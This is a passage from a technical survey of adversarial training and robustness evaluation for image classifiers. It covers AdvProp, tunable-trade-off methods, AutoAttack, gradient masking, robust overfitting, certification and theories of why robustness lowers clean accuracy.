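Kurakin and colleagues had given seemingly opposite advice, that each minibatch should contain both clean and adversarial images. The two findings may be compatible. If a network trains on separate clean and adversarial minibatches but keeps one set of running averages, those averages match neither kind of image, so activations are normalised differently at test time than in training. Mixing the images in each minibatch avoids this mismatch, as does keeping separate statistics for each kind. Kurakin and colleagues also compared different minibatches only under a one-step attack, and their networks had little robustness to iterative attacks, so shared statistics could not have reduced it much.

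With separate statistics, a clean image should go through the clean statistics at test time and an attacked image through the adversarial ones, but the defender does not know which kind has arrived. The attacker can also target any program that tries to tell them apart. Someone who mainly wants robustness can use the adversarial statistics for every input and accept lower accuracy on clean ones.

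Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. It uses adversarial images as extra training data to improve accuracy on ordinary images. The attack and the adversarial loss use an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers, and the clean loss uses the main set, as described in *Fast AdvProp* (2022). The network drops the auxiliary layers at test time, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

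AdvProp raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, by 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, which contains images with noise, blur and similar damage, and by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. Larger networks benefited more. These gains show that adversarial images need not reduce clean accuracy when they have their own batch normalisation statistics. They don't show that AdvProp defends against attacks, because it aims at accuracy on unattacked images. AdvProp also takes much longer than ordinary training.

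### Models whose weight can change after training

Training with a fixed $w$ gives a network one trade-off between the two losses, and changing it usually requires retraining. Once-for-all adversarial training (OAT), from 2020, trains one network for many values of $w$. It adds small layers that rescale the network's internal signals based on $w$. During training, $w$ varies over a chosen set of values, and the operator picks one of them when using the network.

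Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, found that OAT depends heavily on the set of $w$ values used in training. Across different sets, its clean accuracy varied by up to 11.0 points and its robust accuracy by up to 22.0. The extra layers also add parameters and slow the network down.

Their alternative, FLOAT, trains only for the two extremes. The clean half of each minibatch passes through the ordinary weights, while the adversarial half passes through the same weights plus random noise, whose strength is learned separately for each layer. Each half has its own batch normalisation, and both halves count equally in the loss. After training, the operator can scale the noise between zero and its full strength to get intermediate settings. Any noise above zero switches the network to the adversarial batch-normalisation statistics.

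*Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-off* (Kundu, Sundaresan et al., 2023) builds on this with SMART, which gives clean and adversarial images partly different subsets of the weights in the later layers. The paper compares all three methods on CIFAR-10 against two separately trained networks, one at $w = 0$ and one at $w = 1$. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

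| Method | Setting for clean images | Setting for attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate networks | 94.8% / 0.8% | 87.4% / 55.7% |
| OAT | 92.8% / 21.7% | 88.2% / 53.7% |
| FLOAT | 95.2% / 22.0% | 89.0% / 56.3% |
| SMART | 95.3% / 19.4% | 89.0% / 57.8% |

FLOAT and SMART matched or slightly exceeded the separate networks in both settings, and SMART did so with 54% of the usual number of parameters. The clean setting kept about 20% accuracy under attack, presumably because it shares weights with the adversarial one. However, the robust accuracies need stronger tests, because random noise in the weights can make an attacker's gradients less reliable. An attack that averages its gradients over many draws of the noise might lower the accuracies of FLOAT and SMART.

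### Choosing the weight

No value of $w$ or $\beta$ suits every use, so developers have to measure the trade-off on their own data:

1. Train the same network with several weights, for example $w$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, or $\beta$ from 0.1 to 6, and keep all other settings fixed.
2. Measure clean and robust accuracy on validation images, using stronger attacks than the one in training.
3. Plot one accuracy against the other and discard any setting that another setting beats on both.
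4. Estimate the share $q$ of inputs that attackers will alter and how many times as costly an error on an attacked input is as an ordinary error, $r$. Choose the setting with the lowest expected cost:

$$(1-q)\,(1 - A_{\text{clean}}) + q\,r\,(1 - A_{\text{rob}})$$

$A_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean accuracy and $A_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust accuracy. Moving to a more robust setting is worthwhile when $qr/(1-q)$ exceeds the clean accuracy lost divided by the robust accuracy gained.

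For the two separate networks in the last table, going from $w = 0$ to $w = 1$ loses 7.4 points of clean accuracy and gains 54.9 points of robust accuracy, a ratio of 0.13. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training is worthwhile only when attackers alter more than about 12% of inputs. If errors on attacked inputs are ten times as harmful, that threshold drops to 1.3%.

The TRADES sweep allows a finer choice. Suppose attackers alter 10% of inputs and an error on an altered input counts as five ordinary errors. The expected weighted error count per 100 inputs is then 44.6 at $\beta = 0.1$, 39.4 at $\beta = 1$, 39.2 at $\beta = 2$ and 41.1 at $\beta = 5$. The difference between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ is smaller than the variation between training runs, so either value would do.

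Cross-entropy does not measure how much harm errors do, and the logistic example shows that attacked images already have more influence than their weight suggests. Setting $w = q$ may therefore not be the best choice, even though it is simpler and the mixture is the expected loss when attackers alter a share $w$ of inputs.

The estimates of $q$ and $r$ are usually the weakest part of the calculation. A classifier that is easy to fool may also attract more attacks. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. If the gains from a high $\beta$ turn out to be smaller under a stronger attack, the best choice moves towards clean accuracy.

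A sweep multiplies the training time, but its runs can all start from the same partly trained network. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 iterations and reused it for many experiments. Delaying adversarial training by up to 40,000 iterations hardly affected clean accuracy, but the longer delays lowered accuracy under large adversarial changes by up to 4%.

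## Testing the retrained classifier

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Adding more attacks to the test can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

### Counting the images that survive

An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly both unaltered and under every attack tried. Suppose a test uses ten images, and the classifier mislabels image 10 before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B fools it on images 3 and 4. Accuracy is 60% under A and 70% under B. The classifier labels only images 5 to 9 correctly under both attacks, so the measured robust accuracy is 50%, lower than the accuracy under either attack alone.

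Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang. The network's accuracy was 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% under the individual attacks, but it classified only 29.4% of images correctly under all four. Wang and Zhang had reported 58.6% accuracy under attack.

Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 test images and 0.5 points with 10,000, so a test with 1,000 images cannot reliably distinguish two networks whose accuracies differ by one point.

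### Why PGD with a fixed step misleads

PGD is the most common test, and its result depends on the step size the tester chooses. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven fixed step sizes on networks by Mądry and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. The loss soon levelled off except with very small steps, which did no better in the end, so PGD can be a weak attack even when it runs for many steps.

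Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), is the basis for ℓ1-APGD and CAPGD. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ to explore the allowed set and checks its progress at fixed points (after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run). If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check.

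Cross-entropy can also stall the attack, because its gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, and confidence depends on the scale of the class scores. If the scores are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.88, and the attack has a usable gradient. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no label, but the probability given to the other two classes falls to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit precision and leaves PGD with no gradient to follow.

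Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With $f_y$ for the score of the true class and $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{f_y - \max_{j\neq y} f_j}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

In the example it is $-2/5 = -0.4$ at either scale. It becomes positive only when the classifier makes an error.

Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often strongest reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with the DLR loss. APGD reduced it to 54.0% and 48.5% respectively, so the choice of loss evidently mattered more than the step size.

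### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** makes one run of 100 steps.
- **Targeted APGD** uses a version of DLR that aims at one chosen wrong class, and runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. It also tries nine target classes.
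- **Square Attack** changes the image at random and keeps changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and only the classifier's scores, so useless gradients cannot stop it.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks that had no random component. It found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of one obtained using PGD with 180 restarts. The table shows networks trained with methods described earlier.

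| Network | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Free training, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| FGSM with a random start, CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5% | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 99.5% | 95.6% | 92.8% |

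(The original paper by Mądry and colleagues gives 45.8% for CIFAR-10. The 47.0% is the figure that Croce and Hein list for the released network.)

These networks lost between one and five points, so their robustness is mostly real. But even small corrections can change a ranking. Free training and FGSM with a random start had almost equal published scores, but the FGSM network is 1.7 points ahead under AutoAttack.

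For classifiers with a random component, AutoAttack can average 20 gradient computations at each point. Croce and Hein did this for three networks and measured lower accuracy than published for each, in one case 26.3% instead of 52.8%. In three other networks the randomness had little influence, and attacks without averaging were enough, reducing the accuracy of one from 47.6% to 9.9%.

AutoAttack later became the standard test of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy. The second figure is useful because accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and an attack designed for a particular defence may give a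 lower figure. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### Switching losses during an attack

Targeted APGD is the strongest part of AutoAttack on most CIFAR-10 networks, but it repeats the whole search for every target class. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tried to get the same result from a single run. Their simplest version computes its first gradient with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. A refined version, A+, also begins with a few steps that move the image away from the class ranked tenth. They tested both on a wide CIFAR-10 network with 92.4% clean accuracy:

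| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 70.28% | 272 |
| DLR only | 68.23% | 276 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 |

A+ came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. Starting with DLR and finishing with cross-entropy was weaker than using DLR throughout, so the order of the losses matters. On the house-number dataset SVHN, A+ was 0.7 points behind the targeted attack. Running both attacks on the CIFAR-10 network gave 67.25%, hardly lower than the targeted attack alone, so A+ mainly saves time. It is most useful when tests are frequent, such as when choosing between saved versions of a network.

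### Gradient masking

Some classifiers resist gradient attacks only because their gradients are uninformative. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a useful example because its ℓ∞ robustness is real. They trained it on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they tested it on ℓ2 changes, PGD found almost no adversarial examples even at a radius of 4.5, although changes of that size can turn a digit into something people would label differently.

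They then tried a decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted label. Such an attack can start from an image the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. The network was far less robust to this attack than the PGD results had suggested, though still more robust to ℓ2 changes than an ordinary network. PGD probably failed to find these errors because the first layer had learned to apply thresholds to pixels. Small changes that don't cross a threshold have no effect on that layer's output, so the gradient PGD follows is zero there.

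Adversarial logit pairing failed against the attacks it was meant to stop. Later in 2018, Engstrom and colleagues attacked it with stronger optimisation and reduced its reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet to almost zero. Croce and Hein cite another follow-up, by Mosbach and colleagues, as evidence that the success of PGD depends heavily on its step size.

Raina and colleagues took an ordinary classifier of film reviews and divided its class scores by a small constant, called a temperature. This raised its average confidence to 99.98%, and its accuracy under an attack that replaces words rose from 20.4% to 59.3%. The gain was not real, because dividing the scores does not change the predicted label for any text. An attacker can undo the effect by rescaling the scores of a private copy, attacking the copy and submitting the resulting texts to the original. This attack brought accuracy back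 down to 20.5%.

Extreme underconfidence can also hide a classifier's weaknesses. With a very high temperature, the two-class model was about 50% confident in every prediction, and its accuracy under an attack that alters single characters rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. After ordinary calibration, which fits the temperature to clean validation data, accuracy under attack was still 31.5%. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack strongest lowered it to 22.0%.

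Temperature can also produce real robustness when used during training. Training at a temperature of 200 makes the network move its class scores further apart. After calibration, a network trained this way had 31.5% accuracy under the word attack, compared with 21.4% for one trained at the usual temperature. Its clean accuracy was about one point lower.

Several results should make a tester suspect masking:

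- Accuracy stays high at radii where it has to collapse. Mądry and colleagues mention a defence with a reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7, where an attacker can turn every image grey. Its developers had tested it only with FGSM.
- An attack without gradients beats one with gradients, or a transfer attack beats a white-box attack. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack left 88.6% accuracy and APGD 90.6%, a mild version of this sign.
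- A one-step attack does as well as a multi-step attack, or the network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.
- The result changes sharply with the loss. A CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.0% under targeted APGD.
- The attack works best with an extreme step size, such as $2\epsilon$.
- The classifier is almost certain, or almost undecided, on every input.

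The remedy in each case is a different kind of attack. Passing all these checks does not prove that a network is robust.

### Robust overfitting

A sound test can still give a poor result if the developer tests a version of the network from too late in training. Extra epochs rarely do much harm in ordinary training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that they can make an adversarially trained network less robust. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. After that, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, but accuracy on attacked test images also fell, ending at 48.6%.

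The table gives their results for ℓ∞ limits, converted from error to accuracy.

| Dataset and limit | Best accuracy under PGD | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet experiment continued training a published network, whose accuracy fluctuated a great deal in the last epochs. Accuracy dropped less in ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, from 71.6% to 68.9%. This gradual decline is different from catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy collapses suddenly.

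Cutting the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the decline. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness also declined. Standard remedies such as penalising large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images helped somewhat, but none alone did better than stopping training early.

The simplest remedy is to save the network regularly and keep the best version. Choosing that version by its test accuracy would make the reported result too optimistic, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them with PGD at each stage and kept the version with the highest accuracy on them. For a small CIFAR-10 network, this version had 53.1% accuracy on attacked test images, just below the 53.3% of the version that did best on those test images.

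Checkpoint choice also changes the comparison between training methods. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy under attack for TRADES, nearly ten points above the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best checkpoint, using the same type of network and the same test attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

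More recent results suggest that TRADES keeps a small advantage. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.3% / 46.3% | 85.6% / 41.4% |
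| TRADES | 82.4% / 48.0% | 83.0% / 46.8% |
| PIAT with a penalty on score differences | 81.0% / 48.8% | 82.8% / 48.0% |

TRADES leads PGD training in robust accuracy by 1.7 points at their best checkpoints and by 5.4 points at the end of training, so much of its apparent advantage comes from overfitting less. The table also shows that clean accuracy keeps rising while robust accuracy falls. Choosing the most robust checkpoint of the PGD-trained network therefore gives up 1.3 points of clean accuracy, a loss that is part of the trade-off for robustness.

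PIAT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the parameters after every epoch. If $\theta'_{n-1}$ are the parameters carried over from the previous epoch and $\theta_n$ those at the end of the current one, the next epoch starts from

$$\theta'_n = \lambda\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_n, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

The weight on the old parameters rises from 0.18 after the first epoch to 0.93 after epoch 120, so late epochs change the network only slightly. This weighting and a penalty that keeps the relative sizes of the class scores similar on clean and attacked images together reduced the late drop in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.0 points to 0.8.

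PIAT offers a modest gain over carefully choosing a checkpoint from PGD training. Its best checkpoint is 2.5 percentage points more accurate under attack than the best PGD-trained checkpoint, but 3.3 points less accurate on clean images. On a larger network without the penalty, interpolation raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points. CFA, another method in the same comparison, had an even smaller drop in robust accuracy late in training, of 0.7 points.

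### Changes outside the trained set

Robust accuracy at one epsilon is a poor guide to accuracy at larger ones. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other ℓ∞ radii. Accuracy at smaller radii was equal or higher, because a smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Just above the training radius of 0.3, the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply, probably because its pixel thresholds had adapted to that exact value. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined more smoothly. Developers who are unsure of the attacker's limit should therefore plot accuracy against epsilon instead of reporting one number.

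Robustness to attacks under one norm carries over only partly to another. In an extreme case, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 4.9% accuracy under ℓ1 changes. The MNIST network's hidden ℓ2 weakness shows that testing each norm requires a strong attack designed for that norm.

Common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog are not adversarial, but they are usually much larger than the changes used in training. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes about three-quarters of an image's values by more than 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5, eleven times the usual limit of 0.5. Developers therefore cannot predict accuracy on corrupted images from robust accuracy inside a norm ball. AdvProp improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, but it is not a defence, so developers have to measure corruption accuracy for their own network.

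The source of the images can matter as much as the type of change. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors of manipulated faces on one collection of videos and tested them on that collection and another. Adversarial examples made up 20% of the training images. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the attacker and defender used the same detector design, averaged over FGSM, PGD and an attack that also alters image frequencies.

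| Training | Same collection | Other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 53.0% |
| FGSM examples | 31.5% | 66.1% |
| PGD examples | 20.2% | 58.4% |
| PGD examples made on several detectors | 16.1% | 55.7% |

All three kinds of adversarial training helped greatly on familiar data but made attacks somewhat more successful on the other collection. With FGSM training, a standard measure of how well the detectors separate unattacked real and fake images rose from 79.8 to 82.5 on that collection, so the detectors had not simply become worse at their task. But the measure does not depend on the threshold a detector uses to call an image fake, so a shift in that threshold could explain part of the increase in attack success.

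The tests on familiar data probably also overstate the gains from retraining. Serrano and colleagues computed all the test attacks on the original detectors, so even their "white-box" results for retrained detectors come from transferred examples. An attacker with access to a retrained detector would probably succeed more often.

### What certification can prove

Certification tries to prove that the allowed set contains no harmful change, rather than searching for one as an attack does. The share of images with both a correct label and such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no future attack within that set can push accuracy below it.

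For a two-class linear classifier the proof is simple, because the margin can drop by at most $\epsilon\|v\|_1$. If that product is 1.5, an image with a margin of 2 is safe. The proof is harder for networks. Exact methods use general-purpose solvers to consider every allowed change, as Wong and colleagues did for small MNIST networks. These methods often cannot handle large networks, and faster methods compute looser bounds.

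One of the faster methods, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Suppose an input of 0.5 can move by 0.1 either way and feeds two units, $\max(0, x-0.3)$ and $\max(0, 0.7-x)$. The classifier is correct if their sum exceeds 0.3. Each unit lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the method bounds the sum only between 0.2 and 0.6 and cannot certify the input. But the sum is always 0.4, because one unit rises by as much as the other falls. A missing certificate therefore does not mean a successful attack exists.

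Developers can train a network to tighten such bounds. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained this way. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, so 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The network was also the most robust MNIST model in their comparison, more than five points ahead of the one by Mądry and colleagues.

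When Croce and Hein made their comparison in 2020, certified defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training for large changes to CIFAR-10 images. Rice and colleagues list randomised smoothing among the more tractable approaches. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the underlying network, and in practice it holds only with high probability because the program can sample only a finite number of copies. Every certificate also covers only its stated allowed set, so a proof for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 does not cover a digit shifted sideways by two pixels.

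## Why robust training lowers clean accuracy

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how this drop in accuracy grows with the $\ell_\infty$ radius. Their smaller CIFAR-10 network had 92.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training.

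| Radius | Clean, attacked images only | Clean, half attacked | Robust, attacked images only | Robust, half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 88.3% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 84.7% | 41.9% | 37.6% |

Using clean images for half of each batch recovered some clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by a similar amount. On MNIST, training at a radius of 0.1 did not lower clean accuracy (99.4%, against 99.3% for ordinary training), while training at 0.3 lowered it by about two points.

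Researchers disagree about whether the data make such a loss unavoidable or whether it comes from the way networks learn.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a model of the data in which the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. The label $y$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

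When $d = 3{,}072$, $\eta = 0.054$ and $p = 0.95$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.018, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. To maximize clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak features.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\epsilon = 2\eta$, or 0.108, can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. This shifts their mean to $-\eta y$, the mean they would have under the other label, so the averaging classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A perturbation of this size cannot change the sign of the strong feature.

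This attack restricts every classifier, including nonlinear ones. Let $e_1$ be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and $e_2$ its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is

$$\delta = p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2$$

Now consider an attacked input with label $y$ whose strong feature is right. It looks exactly like a clean input with label $-y$ whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier answers $-y$ on such inputs except when it errs, so it gives the correct answer $y$ at a rate of only $e_2$. By the same reasoning, it is correct at a rate of $e_1$ on attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Therefore

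$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; p\,e_2 + (1-p)\,e_1 \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where the last step uses $p \ge 0.5$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% of both, which is the best possible robust accuracy at that level of clean accuracy.

More data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for this distribution, adversarial training of a linear classifier gives the weak features no weight, which lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points.

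"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports similar behaviour in a linear classifier that separates the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with a very weak correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on $\epsilon$. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

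### Non-robust features in photographs

Photographs don't come with a list of strong and weak features, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* looks for them indirectly. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, the feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each image:

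$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, since both lower the loss.

The main experiment works as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as a cat.
2. Make a small change to the image so that an ordinarily trained network labels it a cat.
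3. Store the image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Repeat for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The labels in this training set look random to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% by chance. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images of cats.

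One objection is that the changes might add faint traces of robust features, and a follow-up by Goh found that such leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this by assigning the new class by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A network that learned robust features would then call dogs cats and fail on the test set, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

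These results show that non-robust features exist in CIFAR-10 and help clean accuracy. If adversarial training stops a network from using them, we should expect some loss of clean accuracy. But the experiments don't show that the loss is unavoidable, because robust features might be enough for the same accuracy if a network could learn all of them. The paper describes data on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one with perfect clean and robust accuracy.

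### When the correct label changes inside the allowed set

The striped example of Zhang and colleagues shows a different kind of conflict. The classifier that follows the stripes is perfectly accurate but has a robust error of 1, while a constant classifier has the lowest possible robust error, one half.

The conflict in this example comes from how robust error is defined, not from noise, since an input's position determines its label. The attacker can move an input into the next stripe, where the other label is correct. The classifier gives that correct label, but this counts as an error because the definition compares the answer with the original input's label.

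Pang and colleagues (2022) attribute part of the trade-off to this requirement that predictions stay constant, and argue for a definition of robustness that lets predictions change where the correct ones do. The stripe-following classifier would have no robust error under that definition.

At a radius of 8/255, an attack almost never turns a photograph of a dog into one of a cat, so label changes can't explain much of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Changes in the correct label probabilities are a more plausible explanation. Suppose people looking at a blurred photograph would say "cat" 60% of the time, and 70% of the time after a small change. A loss that pushes both predictions towards the same probability, such as the TRADES penalty, then trains the network to be slightly wrong on at least one of them. Nobody knows the correct probabilities, so a training program has to estimate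 them.

### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness do not conflict on image data. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. For such data, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than $r$.

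To prove this, let the classifier choose the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. A cat image is at distance 0 from the set of cats and at least $2r$ from every other class. After a change smaller than $r$, it is less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

They then measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images with different labels in four datasets. One of these, Restricted ImageNet, groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

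| Dataset | Twice the usual radius | Between training images | Between test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The classes are far enough apart in every row, except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They add that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model are not separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value.

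This reply is weak because a sample from the Tsipras model would pass the same test. In 50,000 inputs drawn from the version above with 3,072 weak features, the closest two with different labels would be more than 3 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, while twice the attack radius is 0.22. Two inputs are far apart in this distance if they differ a lot in just one feature, and with so many features nearly every pair does. Yet no classifier for this distribution can be both highly accurate and robust, so we can't tell from distances between sampled images whether the underlying classes are separate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution, but they argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

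Even if the classes are separate, training may be unable to find the robust classifier. The classifier in the proof needs the distance from an input to every possible cat image, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of cats. A new cat image may be at least 0.22 away from every training image of another class and even further from every training image of a cat.

### Boundaries that a simple model cannot draw

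A robust classifier may also exist that the model cannot represent. Take two inputs of class A, at $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 4)$, and one of class B, at $(3, 1)$. A straight line separates the classes. Each A input is 3 from the B input in $\ell_\infty$ distance, so with $\epsilon = 1$ the allowed sets of A and B do not touch. But the attacker can move the two A inputs to $(1, -1)$ and $(5, 3)$, and B lies halfway between these points. Any straight line that keeps both of them on the A side also puts B there. A linear classifier therefore cannot be both accurate and robust on these inputs, although a classifier with a bent boundary can.

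Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, cite a bound that Nakkiran proved for linear classifiers on one particular problem:

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. If $\gamma$ were one half, a classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran's explanation is that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so a more complex model could achieve both.

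The experiments of Mądry and colleagues partly support this. Under PGD training, their smallest networks gave every image the same label, and the adversarial loss fell as they made the networks larger. But size can't be the main limit for larger networks. Yang and colleagues used PGD to train a CIFAR-10 network that correctly labelled 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, so it could represent a boundary that was accurate and robust around nearly all of its training images. On test images, its accuracy was only 83.5% without an attack and 43.5% under attack.

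### Too few training images

Those gaps suggest that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple model, which *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates. The model has two classes whose means are negatives of each other, and each input is its class mean plus random noise.

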